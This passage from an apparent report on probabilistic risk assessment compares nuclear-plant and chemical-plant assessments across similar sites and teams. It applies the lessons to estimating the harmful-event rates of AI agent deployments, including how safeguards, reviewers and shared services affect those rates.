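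With more than two deployments, a hierarchical model can estimate the weight from data. It assumes that each deployment has its own rate and that these rates come from a common distribution, whose spread analysts estimate from all the deployments together. This is the modern form of the two-stage procedure that Kaplan and Garrick mentioned for nuclear plants. The more alike the known deployments' rates are, the more the model pulls a new deployment's estimate toward their average. Suppose the company has a dozen similar agents that average 5 events per 100,000 hours. If their rates have a standard deviation of 5, a gamma distribution with that mean and spread counts as 1 event in 20,000 hours. Adding the target's 2 events in 10,000 hours gives 3 events in 30,000 hours, or 10 per 100,000. If the standard deviation is only 1, the distribution counts as 25 events in 500,000 hours, and the estimate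 falls to 5.3 per 100,000.

This only makes sense if the new deployment is similar enough to the others that nobody could say, before seeing its record, whether its rate was likely to be above or below the average. A target deployment with wider permissions than the other twelve fails that condition. The analysts would have to model the difference explicitly, and with no similar deployment on record, they would have to estimate its effect by judgement.

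A new deployment will often have had no harmful events, and estimating its rate as zero would be too optimistic. By the rule of three, after T hours without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/T. The rule follows from the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of no events in T hours at a rate of λ per hour is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5% when λT is about 3.0, so any higher rate would have produced at least one event with a probability above 95%. The earlier discussion of incomplete lists used the same rule to set a bound of three unforeseen failures a year after one year without any.

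For a target with 10,000 event-free hours, the bound is 30 per 100,000 hours, fifteen times the reference's rate. Lowering it to the reference's 2 per 100,000 would take 150,000 event-free hours, three quarters of the reference deployment's total hours. With harms this rare, the company will have to decide whether to launch long before it has enough data from the target to confirm the borrowed rate. Until then, the estimate depends mostly on how much weight the company gave the reference.

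## What assessments of similar nuclear reactors showed

The nuclear industry has the longest record of using one system's risk assessment to judge others. That record begins with the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, led a team of about sixty people on the study over three years. They analysed two plants in detail and used them to represent the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have operating by about 1980.

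The two plants represented the two main types of commercial reactor. Surry 1, in Virginia, is a pressurised-water reactor. High pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling, and this water heats a separate circuit to make steam. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, is a boiling-water reactor, in which the water around the fuel turns to steam and drives the turbine directly.

The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, so 100 reactors would have one core melt every 200 years on average. Rasmussen's team refused to multiply the per-reactor figure by 1,000 to get an estimate for the year 2000. Doing so would assume that reactors built over the next 25 years would be the same as those then under construction, and experience with cars and aircraft suggested that later ones would be safer. However, the first 100 reactors also differed from one another,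 so the estimate for them relied on a similar assumption.

### Two prototypes for a hundred plants

The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974), which sponsored the study until the NRC took over, raised this objection when they reviewed a draft. They accepted the two plants as prototypes only to the degree that the plants were typical, and the draft didn't contain enough information to judge that. The rules had changed a lot between the late 1950s, when the first plant was designed, and the early 1970s, when the hundredth was. The staff thought only a detailed study of a plant could support a risk estimate of this depth.

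The staff listed some unusual features of the two plants. Surry had a containment building kept below atmospheric pressure, an elevated canal for its cooling water, and an unusual piping arrangement that mattered in the "V sequence", an accident in which coolant escapes through connected pipes and carries radioactive material past the containment. Peach Bottom had an unusual system for controlling the order in which its control rods move. Both plants normally fed their emergency electrical circuits from the outside grid. The staff asked Rasmussen's team to list all such features and work out how much they biased the result.

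A company with several AI agents could do the same exercise with little effort. Before applying deployment A's result to other agents, it would list what is unusual about A. The list would include A's human reviewer, because A's rate of harmful events would be ten times higher without one.

Despite this objection, the Atomic Energy Commission staff agreed with the study that the risk was very low. They thought the study had substantially overestimated the frequency of core melts, even though it had left out some initiating events, such as severe earthquakes. A broad conclusion like this can hold even if the reactors used as prototypes were atypical. The study had estimated that non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, so the comparison would still favor reactors if the nuclear estimate were ten times too low. An error that large would invalidate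 a specific figure, such as one core melt every 200 years.

The NRC later appointed an outside review group under H. W. Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had greatly understated its margins of error. The study had given its probabilities as accurate to within a factor of five either way. The review group found that it had too little data, no adequate way to quantify common-cause failures, and some incorrect statistical methods. Other flaws made the estimate too high. For example, the study gave operators no credit for adapting during an accident, as they had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

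The group still judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could apply it well enough to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. The study counted about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a core melt, which by the rule of three shows only that the rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 300 times lower, and the support for that lower figure came entirely from the model.

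The study's model of how radioactive material spreads described reactor sites as a class, and Lewis and colleagues warned against applying it to an individual site without significant refinement. An average over many sites can be accurate for the country as a whole but still be wrong for a particular town.

### The same two plants in 1990

In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that again included Surry and Peach Bottom. Its chapter *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage* compares the new results with those of 1975. The median core damage frequency had fallen at both plants, more clearly at Peach Bottom, but the old and new uncertainty ranges still overlapped considerably.

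The ranking of likely accident causes had changed too, even though Lewis and colleagues had praised the 1975 study for identifying which classes of accident mattered most. In 1975, most of Surry's core damage frequency came from loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe or seal breaks and cooling water escapes. Peach Bottom's came mainly from failures to shut down the chain reaction after a disturbance and failures to remove the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown. By 1990, the largest contributor at both plants was station blackout, in which a plant loses outside power and its own emergency generators fail.

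The NRC's analysts gave two reasons for the differences. A PRA describes a plant at one point in time, and the owners had changed both plants in the roughly fifteen years between these two PRAs. The analysts had also learned more about how reactors fail and how crews can recover.

At Surry, these two influences worked against each other. Experience had shown that the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps could fail, and including such failures raised the estimated frequency of small loss-of-coolant accidents tenfold. But the owner had also connected the emergency water systems of Surry's two reactors, so that each could draw on the other's. The connections lowered the total by more than the seal failures raised it.

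If the owner of a similar plant with only one reactor had relied on Surry's 1975 assessment, the owner would have missed the risk from the pump seals, and the plant would have had no second reactor to draw on. News that Surry's estimate had fallen would have been falsely reassuring. When a reference deployment's risk changes, the target's owner needs to know why, because the new knowledge may apply to the target while the improvement does not.

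Peach Bottom's estimate fell partly because the owner had improved the plant's protection against failed shutdowns and partly because the analysis had changed. Better simulations showed that the reactor would produce less power during a failed shutdown than analysts had believed. The new analysis also allowed for operators venting the containment and for some chance of cooling the core after the containment had failed.

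One of the unusual features from the 1974 list, the canal that supplies Surry's cooling water, seems to have mattered. According to the NRC, the canal may drain during a station blackout. The crew would then have to refill it after power returned before they could remove heat from the containment. An analyst who copied Surry's accident sequences to a plant without such a canal would include a problem the plant didn't have.

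### Comparing plants within one study

The 1990 study assessed three pressurised-water reactors (Surry, Sequoyah and Zion) and two boiling-water reactors (Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf). Each plant's true core damage frequency had a 90% probability of lying within a range whose top was roughly 10 to 100 times its bottom. The NRC therefore concluded that analysts should calculate the probability that one plant's frequency is lower than another's, rather than only compare their averages. Analysts could be fairly confident that Grand Gulf had a lower frequency than Surry or Sequoyah, but the difference between Surry and Sequoyah was not very significant.

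However, overlapping ranges can exaggerate the doubt about how plants compare when the plants share an uncertain input, as the two support agents shared the model's follow rate. An important uncertain input shared by the pressurised-water reactors was how readily their pump seals fail. To compare two such plants properly, analysts would have to draw one value for seal failure and use it in both models.

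Both boiling-water reactors had much lower estimates than the three pressurised-water reactors, but the NRC declined to conclude that boiling-water reactors are safer in general. They have more systems for pumping water into the core, but the frequency of station blackouts probably depends more on a plant's electrical supply, which has little to do with the type of reactor. A boiling-water reactor with an unreliable supply could be less safe than a pressurised-water reactor with a good one.

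Applying Peach Bottom's results to a similar plant could be misleading. Its blackout frequency was low mainly because its diesel generators were about ten times as reliable as those of an average plant, which the analysts attributed to a high-quality maintenance program. Another plant could have the same generators and wiring without the same maintenance crew. Similarly, two AI agents with identical permission checks will have different risks if only one of the companies using them keeps its list of protected tables up to date.

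The site can also dominate the result. In the earthquake analysis of Peach Bottom, some equipment contributed significantly to the risk because the model of local earthquakes gave a high probability of strong ones, even though none of that equipment was much weaker than generic data would suggest. The same equipment would have a different risk at another site.

### 108 reactors, assessed one by one

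In November 1988 the NRC asked the owners of all US nuclear plants to examine them for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents. The owners submitted 75 Individual Plant Examinations, covering 108 reactors. The examinations are the best available test of whether reactors of similar design have similar risks.

Camp, Dingman and colleagues, in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, grouped the reactors by design. They divided the pressurised-water reactors into five groups, by manufacturer and, for Westinghouse plants, by the number of cooling loops. Core damage frequencies generally varied more within groups than between them, which suggests that design did not largely determine the risk. Westinghouse's three-loop plants generally had the highest frequencies and Babcock & Wilcox's plants the lowest, but the difference between the two groups' averages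 was only about as large as the spread within either group.

The boiling-water reactors, sorted into three groups by age of design, were more alike. Apart from a few outliers, their frequencies lay within a factor of ten of one another. For both types of reactor, the group with the most plants had the widest spread. This is partly to be expected, because a larger group is more likely to include an extreme value. But group size can't explain why the pressurised-water groups overlapped so much.

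Knowing the average for a plant's design group narrows the estimate somewhat, but an owner who used the assessment of another plant in the group as a baseline could easily be as far off as one who used a plant from a different group.

Design affected particular accident sequences in predictable ways. Boiling-water reactors had fewer core damage accidents from lost coolant because they have more ways of replacing it. After a leak, Combustion Engineering's plants switch automatically to recirculating water, while Babcock & Wilcox's require the crew to do it by hand. Plants with more automation tended to have lower failure rates for this step. An owner could reasonably use a finding like this about one step from another plant's assessment without adopting that plant's total risk estimate.

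### Power, cooling water and other support systems

Much of the spread came from support systems, which supply electricity, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air to the equipment that protects the core. Camp and colleagues found that these systems varied considerably between plants and were important to the results at most of them, because one failure in a support system can disable several safety systems at once.

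At the Zion plant near Chicago, for instance, the component cooling water system had redundant pumps and valves, but all its water flowed through one common pipe. The NRC's 1990 analysis found that if that water stopped, the coolant pumps' seals would overheat and leak, and the high-pressure pumps that should replace the lost coolant would fail because they needed the same cooling water. Losing the cooling water would therefore both cause the accident and disable the defence against it. An analyst who counted the emergency pumps without checking what they depended on would miss this problem.

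An AI deployment has support systems too, such as its login service and the server that stores its permissions. Suppose both of deployment A's safeguards depend on a login service that is down 1% of the time, and that during an outage every write goes through without a check or a review. If the safeguards failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. With the shared service, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.015, which raises A's rate of harmful events from 0.02 to 0.06 a year. Two companies with the same agent and safeguards could therefore have rates that differ by a factor of three because of a service that neither considers part of the product.

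### How much of the spread is real

Camp and colleagues attributed the spread in the Individual Plant Examinations to differences between the plants, in modelling assumptions, and in the data, including estimates of human error. Only the differences between plants are differences in risk. They did not quantify how much each source contributed to the spread. *Core damage frequency perspectives for BWR 3/4 and Westinghouse 4-loop plants* (1995), which looked at two of the most varied groups, concluded that plant-specific design and operation often drove the results but that modelling also mattered for some classes of accident.

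Some of the modelling differences affected whole design groups. The oldest boiling-water reactors have isolation condensers, which cool the reactor during a blackout, and these plants had lower estimated frequencies for some classes of accident. But Camp and colleagues noted that some owners had generally ignored leaks from the recirculation pumps' seals in their assessments, and such leaks would make the condensers ineffective. Part of the older plants' advantage may therefore come from the modelling rather than the design. Similarly, most Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants had a lower estimated risk from seal failures because the industry believed their seals were less prone to damage. If that belief was wrong, those assessments all underestimated the risk.

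Real differences in human error are especially hard to separate from differences in how analysts model it. For failures to shut down the chain reaction in boiling-water reactors, most of the variation in the estimates came from how analysts had modelled the operators' mistakes. The estimate is the same whether a crew actually responds slowly or the analyst only assumes that it does.

A single research program produced all the results in the 1990 study of five plants and still found significant differences among them, which the NRC attributed to design and operating practice. Real differences therefore account for part of the spread, though nobody can tell how much from the totals alone. Having several teams assess the same system is one way to measure the rest, because any disagreement must then come from the teams.

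### Plants built from the same drawings

Twin plants offer a stricter test than design groups. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) compared the published assessments of three pairs. David Lochbaum was a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety. He wanted the NRC to stop using such assessments to justify relaxing its rules.

| Plants | Owners | Difference between the assessments |
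|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | Different | A flood in the same room is 10 times as likely to damage the core at Callaway, and a small loss-of-coolant accident is 20 times as likely to |
| Indian Point 2 and 3 | Different | Unit 3's core damage frequency is 27% higher |
| Sequoyah and Watts Bar | Same | Watts Bar's core damage frequency was 8.8 times as high, later revised to 2.1 times |

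Lochbaum's strongest example is a pair of reactors, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. Their owners built them from the same blueprints and materials, and the NRC licensed them within a year of each other. At Callaway, the most likely cause of core damage was a flood in Room 3101, which holds electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has the same room with similar equipment, but its analysts estimated that such a flood was one-tenth as likely to damage the core. Lochbaum attributed the gap to differences in methods and assumptions, though he did not rule out real differences in maintenance or procedures. Peach Bottom's generators showed that such differences can be large.

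Both explanations count against reusing one plant's assessment for another. If the difference is real, plants built from the same drawings don't have the same risk. If it comes from the analysis, an owner that used the twin plant's assessment would have gotten a very different answer than its own analysts would have given.

Such a difference also affects the predicted benefit of a change, even when two assessments agree on the total risk. Suppose both plants had a total core damage frequency of 50 in a million per year (an invented figure), of which floods contributed 20 at Callaway and 2 at Wolf Creek. A barrier that halved the risk from floods would reduce the total by 20% at Callaway but only 2% at Wolf Creek, a tenfold difference that could affect whether the barrier is worth buying.

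The Indian Point comparison is much weaker evidence. The two reactors stand side by side in New York State and come from the same manufacturer. Unit 3's owner explained that one team had used large event trees and small fault trees while the other had done the reverse, and called the two results "basically similar". That seems fair, because the totals differed by only 27%, while the uncertainty about a single plant in the 1990 study covered a factor of at least ten or so. The teams disagreed more about some individual events. For example, Unit 3's team thought one type of loss-of-coolant accident 89% more likely than Unit 2's team did.

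Sequoyah and Watts Bar, both in Tennessee, have the same design and the same owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Lochbaum cites one core damage accident in 26,525 years for Sequoyah and one in 3,030 years for Watts Bar, the newer plant. (The Watts Bar rate is 8.8 times the Sequoyah rate, although his summary says 13.) The owner later recalculated Watts Bar's figure as one in 12,500 years. Lochbaum suggests that it adjusted the numbers until they met the NRC's safety goal, but he doesn't say which inputs it changed or show that the changes were unjustified. A second analysis may properly remove overcautious assumptions from the first, as happened at Peach Bottom. The Sequoyah assessment he cites also dates from 1998, while the first Watts Bar figure dates from 1994. Still, the owner revised Watts Bar's estimated risk by a factor of four, and a company that had used the first figure for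 a sister plant would have needed to know about the revision.

### Errors that every copy shares

Lochbaum also criticized PRAs for assuming that a plant's design was adequate, even though US plants reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. This criticism matters more for copies of a design than for single plants. When he raised it at an NRC briefing in 1999, Ashok Thadani, the agency's director of research, agreed that the assumption was "a recognized weakness". Thadani explained that a plant either has a design problem or doesn't, so analysts can't treat the problem as a random event.

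Uncertainty about a design flaw has different consequences for a fleet of identical plants than for a fleet of plants with independent designs. If each design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, ten plants with independent designs will have one flawed plant on average, and most of the ten will usually be sound. Ten plants with the same design have a 90% chance of containing no flawed plants and a 10% chance of all being flawed. The average is the same, but if the shared design is flawed, there are no sound plants to rely on. Similarly, AI deployments that use the same model share any flaw in that model.

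### Standards for the assessments

When Lochbaum wrote, the NRC had neither set a formal standard for PRAs nor endorsed one from the industry. Owners defined core damage differently, some by the water level in the reactor vessel and others by the temperature or oxidation of the metal around the fuel. The frequencies reported for two plants could therefore differ because their owners were counting different events.

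The NRC knew that PRA quality was a problem. Its 1996 draft report on the plant examinations, *Individual Plant Examination Program*, has a chapter on what makes a good PRA, with sections on initiating events, data and human reliability. The agency later endorsed a standard written by the engineering societies ASME and the American Nuclear Society. According to the NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the standard covers core damage and large early releases of radioactive material, from causes inside and outside the plant, while the reactor is running at power. The current guide for judging whether a plant's PRA meets the requirements is the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (2020).

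Reviewers outside the team that built the model compare the model with the standard. Lewis and colleagues had called peer review the best way to ensure that such a complex analysis is credible, and complained that the 1975 study was so hard to follow that it was nearly impossible to review properly.

Common definitions and outside review should reduce the spread in results that comes from differences between analysts. But they can't make an assessment of one plant valid for another, because crews, sites and cooling systems differ.

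### Judging a change at one plant

US regulators used PRA mostly to compare the risk at a single plant before and after a change. The NRC's guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, reissued in 2018, covers changes to the terms of a plant's license.

The guide counts an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year as very small. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner must show that the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases.

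These limits are far smaller than the disagreements between assessments. When the Tennessee Valley Authority recalculated Watts Bar's frequency, the figure fell by about 250 in a million, which is 25 times the largest increase the NRC would normally consider. Nobody could detect an increase of 1 in a million by comparing two separate studies, so the limits make sense only for comparing two runs of the same model.

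Lochbaum objected that even this was guesswork, like balancing a checkbook without all the deposit slips. His analogy is only partly right, because if the PRA leaves out an accident sequence that the change doesn't affect, both totals are too low by the same amount. The error cancels out when the owner subtracts one total from the other, though it would distort their ratio.

The objection is much stronger when the change makes an omitted problem worse. Lochbaum's example is the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, where the NRC allowed the owner to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate, the probability that a valve is broken when the plant needs it is about half the test interval multiplied by that rate, so the longer interval makes this about five times as likely. Most PRAs assumed constant rates and ignored ageing, according to NRC training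 material that Lochbaum quotes. If the valves deteriorate with age, the true increase is more than fivefold, and the PRA underestimates it because it omits ageing, which has a greater effect when tests are further apart.

The same check would be useful for an AI company that wants to review its agents less often. The company's risk model can omit accident sequences that reviews don't affect without distorting the comparison, but not a slow drift in the agents' behavior that only reviewers would notice.

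The NRC is still changing its risk criteria. In August 2026 it asked for comments on its draft guide *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes acceptable ways to develop broader measures of a plant's risk and corresponding objectives. A separate NRC proposal would add to the regulations new definitions of which accidents a design must withstand and which it need not.

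US rules for new reactors come closer to allowing the reuse that an AI company would want. Under 10 CFR Part 52, the NRC can certify a standard design, with a PRA of that design, before anyone has chosen a site. A company that wants to build the reactor may start from that PRA, but it must add its site's conditions and any departures from the standard design, and keep the PRA up to date. For the support agents, the certified part might cover the model and the standard permission check. The PRA for each deployment would still have to include that deployment's mix of instructions, its reviewers' miss rate and the services its safeguards depend on.

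## How far assessors differ on the same system

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran a series of exercises to find out how uncertain risk assessments are. In each exercise, several teams assessed the same system. The exercises covered system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability, and the modelling of event sequences (Poucet 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). In the common-cause failure exercise, ten teams assessed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*). Fifteen teams from eleven countries joined the human reliability exercise (Poucet 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

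In an early exercise on system reliability, the error ranges that individual teams gave were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Aniello Amendola of the Joint Research Centre published this finding in 1986, and *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) repeats it. For anyone reusing an assessment, a team's own error range is therefore a poor guide to what another competent team would have concluded.

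### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Lauridsen and colleagues report on ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from companies, universities, research institutes and a regulator analysed the same ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the site once, and could question the staff.

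Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. For a break in one 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of the disagreement had little to do with risk. The instructions were ambiguous about how much pipe to count, so the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres for another pipe. One team assumed the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. The teams also used different databases of equipment failures, and sometimes took different numbers from the same database.

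The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked the teams to recalculate.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship's unloading connection | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of a truck's unloading connection | 25,000 | 14,000 |
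| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the spread fell to a factor of 10 to 100 for everything except the truck's unloading connection. They overstate the improvement, because the spread for the truck's tank grew twentyfold when one team raised its estimate from 7 in a billion to about 5 in a million per year.

The truck connection had a different problem. One team split the failure into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly fitted flange. It found published data only for the mechanical break and had to guess the other three, which made up most of its total. Without that team, the spread would be 40. Lauridsen and colleagues call its estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but nobody knows the true rate, and the other teams may have left out real causes.

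The teams disagreed about consequences too. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escapes at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would contain it, and one team assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. Estimates of how far away the gas could kill ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. People assessing an AI deployment could also interpret a phrase like "serious data breach" differently.

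Some conclusions held despite these differences. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant, and every team that calculated the risk to these people found that it exceeded the Dutch limit, although the teams' estimates of the number of people affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year ranged from 20 to 2,000. In the first round, six teams also largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. The seventh team had only counted how many independent failures each accident required, which ignores how strong each barrier against the accident is, and its ranking was completely different.

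### Predictions checked against operators

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a required action. Researchers can test these estimates by observing real operators in a simulator, whereas no one could check the ammonia estimates against real accidents.

For the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), thirteen teams predicted how fourteen reactor crews would perform in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance hadn't seen the predictions.

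Some scenarios began with a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor. Others began with a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water into the steam circuit. After the highest and lowest predictions were removed, the remaining failure probabilities for a given action differed by a factor of up to about 10 in the feedwater scenarios and about 100 in the tube scenarios. No method was consistently more cautious than the others, and the same method could give one of the highest probabilities for one action and one of the lowest for another.

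Nearly every team in the Halden study used a different method, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the people applying it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up designed to separate the two. Nine teams predicted how four crews would perform in an American plant's simulator, and four of the methods were each used by two teams. The teams could also visit the plant and interview its staff, which the Halden teams could not.

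Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that, for most actions, two teams using the same method estimated failure probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. They trace much of the difference to choices that the methods leave open, such as how finely to divide a task, how much time the crew needs, and whether to give credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. One large discrepancy arose because a team had misunderstood which failure it was meant to assess. The teams' probabilities differed widely even for the easiest action. All the teams ranked it as the easiest, but they had no common view of how often a trained crew fails when conditions are good.

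### When a ratio measures the teams

If one team assesses deployment A, another assesses deployment B, and B's risk comes out five times as high, the difference could come from the teams rather than the deployments, as the ammonia plant shows. The table gives the teams' recalculated estimates for two pairs of similar equipment, in failures per million years. The two pipes had the same assumed length and hours of use.

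| Team | 8-inch pipe | 10-inch pipe | Ratio | Ship connection | Truck connection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 480 | 2.4 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.9 | none given | – | 480 | 0.15 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 8,000 | 2,100 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5,000 | 2.7 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 54 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 13 | 0.5 | 26 |

Teams 3 and 4 each consider the 8-inch and 10-inch pipes equally likely to break, but team 3's estimates are about five times team 4's. Anyone who compared team 3's estimate for the 8-inch pipe with team 4's estimate for the 10-inch pipe would conclude that the 8-inch pipe was about five times as likely to break, even though the difference comes entirely from using two teams.

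Four of the five available ratios for the pipes are close to 1 because those teams used nearly the same failure rate per metre for both pipes, which cancels out in the ratio. Team 7 used a rate ten times as high for the 10-inch pipe.

The teams agreed less about the unloading connections. All six thought the ship's connection more likely to fail than the truck's, but their estimates of how many times more likely ranged from 4 to 3,200. Each kind of connection needed its own data and its own guesses, so fewer shared errors cancelled out in the ratio. Comparing one team's figure for the ship with another's for the truck can reverse the order. With team 7's figure for the ship and team 3's for the truck, the truck's connection appears 160 times as likely to fail.

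How large must a difference be to stand out? Suppose that 90% of teams assessing one deployment would land within a tenfold range, which is roughly what the Halden feedwater scenarios produced. Suppose also that their results follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. The tenfold range is then 1 unit wide in powers of ten, or 0.5 either side of the middle. The difference between two independent results varies √2 times as much as a single result, so its 90% range is 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 either way. Converting back gives

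10^0.71 ≈ 5.1.

Two teams assessing identical deployments would therefore differ by more than a factor of 5.1 about one time in ten. A reported risk ratio of 5 between A and B is barely distinguishable from no difference, and the halving of risk from a better model would be too small to detect.

The ratio of 40 between the two support agents exceeds the threshold of 5.1, so B would still count as riskier if separate teams had assessed the agents. The true ratio could then be anywhere from about 8 to 200. If the range between teams were a hundredfold, as in the tube scenarios, the threshold would rise to 26 and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to about 1,000. The company would still know that B was riskier, but would have little idea by how much.

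Hiring more teams lowers the threshold slowly. If four independent teams assessed each of the two deployments, eight assessments in all, and the company averaged their results on the logarithmic scale, a tenfold range would give a threshold of about 2.3.

### Getting assessors to agree

Having one team assess both deployments is cheaper, and the team's habitual errors tend to cancel, but only if it treats both sides alike. One Halden team gave a failure probability of 0.025 to an action that all seven crews who faced it failed, and 0.31 to an action that none of seven crews failed. It therefore rated the second action about 12 times as likely to fail as the first, although the crews' results ran the other way. In the tube scenarios, which included the first action, the team had assumed that crews would understand the situation once they had opened the right procedure. In the feedwater scenarios,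 it had estimated the chance that crews would fail to understand the situation.

So the team also needs to use one model structure for both deployments, with the same list of failure causes and the same rules for dividing up tasks. If the assessment of A includes the chance that a reviewer misunderstands a change, the assessment of B must include it too. Where the deployments really differ, the team should explicitly add or remove the relevant part of the model and keep the rest the same.

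Shared data can greatly reduce the spread between assessors' estimates, which fell from 20,000 to 6 for the 10-inch pipe. A company could give every assessor the same count of harmful instructions, the same test results and a written definition of the harm. Lauridsen and colleagues also want analysts to report their assumptions clearly enough for an authority to check them, though they admit a complete list is hard to produce.

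A company that relies on one team won't see how much another would have disagreed. It can find out through blind repetition, in which a second team assesses both deployments without seeing the first team's numbers. The company then compares the two teams' ratios of one deployment's estimated risk to the other's. If the teams' totals differ tenfold but both ratios are near 40, the comparison is fairly reliable. If the ratios are 4 and 400, the company should find out which assumption caused the gap before it uses either.

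### When every team is wrong

Assessment teams can agree and still be wrong. In both simulator studies, many teams underestimated how difficult the hardest actions were. In one of these actions, at Halden, the crew had five minutes to shut a second valve behind a relief valve that had stuck partly open while its indicator showed "closed". All seven crews who saw the false reading failed, which was almost inevitable unless they had some reason to distrust the indicator.

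The hardest action in the American study was protecting the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps after the seals lost cooling, and all four crews failed at it. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes how an unrelated electrical fault set off many alarms, which kept the crews busy and hid the loss of cooling. Liao and colleagues attribute the teams' optimistic predictions partly to shallow analysis and partly to wrong conclusions from interviews with plant staff. Access to the plant didn't protect the teams from this error and may have contributed to it.

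Teams also erred together in the other direction. In the harder feedwater scenario, two of three water gauges were stuck above the level at which crews should start emergency cooling, and seven of ten crews started too late to keep the steam generators from running dry. Once the generators were dry, these crews had new information, and all seven started the cooling within the next 25 minutes, before the core would have been damaged. Most teams had assumed that a crew that had failed once would probably fail again.

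These failure counts can't be read as accident rates, because the researchers set stricter time limits than most PRAs use and made some scenarios hard on purpose. There were also too few crews to learn much about easy actions. When none of fourteen crews failed, the 90% range for the failure probability still ran from 0.0001 to 0.13. The simulator runs could therefore show that estimates for hard actions were far too low, but could not confirm that a failure probability was low.

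An error that all the assessors share distorts a comparison when it affects one deployment more than the other. Suppose a company adds a human reviewer to deployment B, but B's screen marks every change as "verified" whether or not anything has checked it. Five teams might all assume that B's reviewer misses 10% of errors, as A's does. If the label makes B's reviewer miss 70%, B's true risk is seven times what the teams calculated, and their ratio of B's risk to A's is too low by the same factor. A sixth team would probably make the same mistake, but the company could detect it by planting known errors in the changes that B's reviewer sees and counting how many get through.

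## Structured estimates of AI risk

AI systems have much shorter failure records than reactors or chemical plants, so attempts to apply PRA to AI have relied mostly on structured judgement. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a nonprofit project, has adapted PRA into a spreadsheet for grading the risks of a general-purpose AI system, with the aim of estimating absolute risk. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built numerical models of particular cyberattacks carried out with and without AI, to show how much AI adds to the existing risk.

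### Why a neural network has no parts list

Engineers can assess a power grid by mapping how its generators, transformers and breakers connect, then combining their failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues at CARMA explain why this method fails for modern AI. Despite much research on how neural networks work inside, nobody can easily break one into smaller mechanical parts, so there are no component failure rates to combine.

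The network's decision rules are also opaque, and fine-tuning or a new release can change them. The system may fail in ways its designers never considered. An average time between failures means little for such a system, which Wisakanto and colleagues compare to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

This is a good argument against drawing a fault tree of the model's insides, but analysts can still draw an event tree around the model. In the example of the two support agents, the model is represented by a single number, the 2% of harmful instructions it follows, which testers can measure from outside. The permission check and the human reviewer are ordinary components. The argument does cast doubt on whether 2% will still be right after the next update, or once attackers invent a new kind of instruction.

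### Listing the hazards and tracing the pathways

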